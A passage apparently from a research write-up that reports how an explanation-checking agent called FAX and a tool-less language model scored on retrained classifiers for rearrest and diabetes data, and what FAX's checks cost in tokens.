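FAX scored 0.71 on the retrained classifiers, about the same as before. The score of the language model without tools fell from 0.74 to 0.68 according to the paper's text, but to 0.60 according to its tables. The fall came mainly from the rearrest data. On the diabetes data, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.79 after glucose was removed. Retraining also changes a classifier in other ways, and the prompts for the model without tools lacked the description of the data that FAX received. Kim and colleagues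 therefore treat the result only as a sign that general knowledge can pass for faithfulness on familiar datasets.

With its checks, FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the same agent without them. FAX also has to run the classifier on edited inputs, which a lender can do but an applicant usually can't. Attribution is still useful as a source of hypotheses, because an agent may never test a feature that neither SHAP nor general knowledge suggests.
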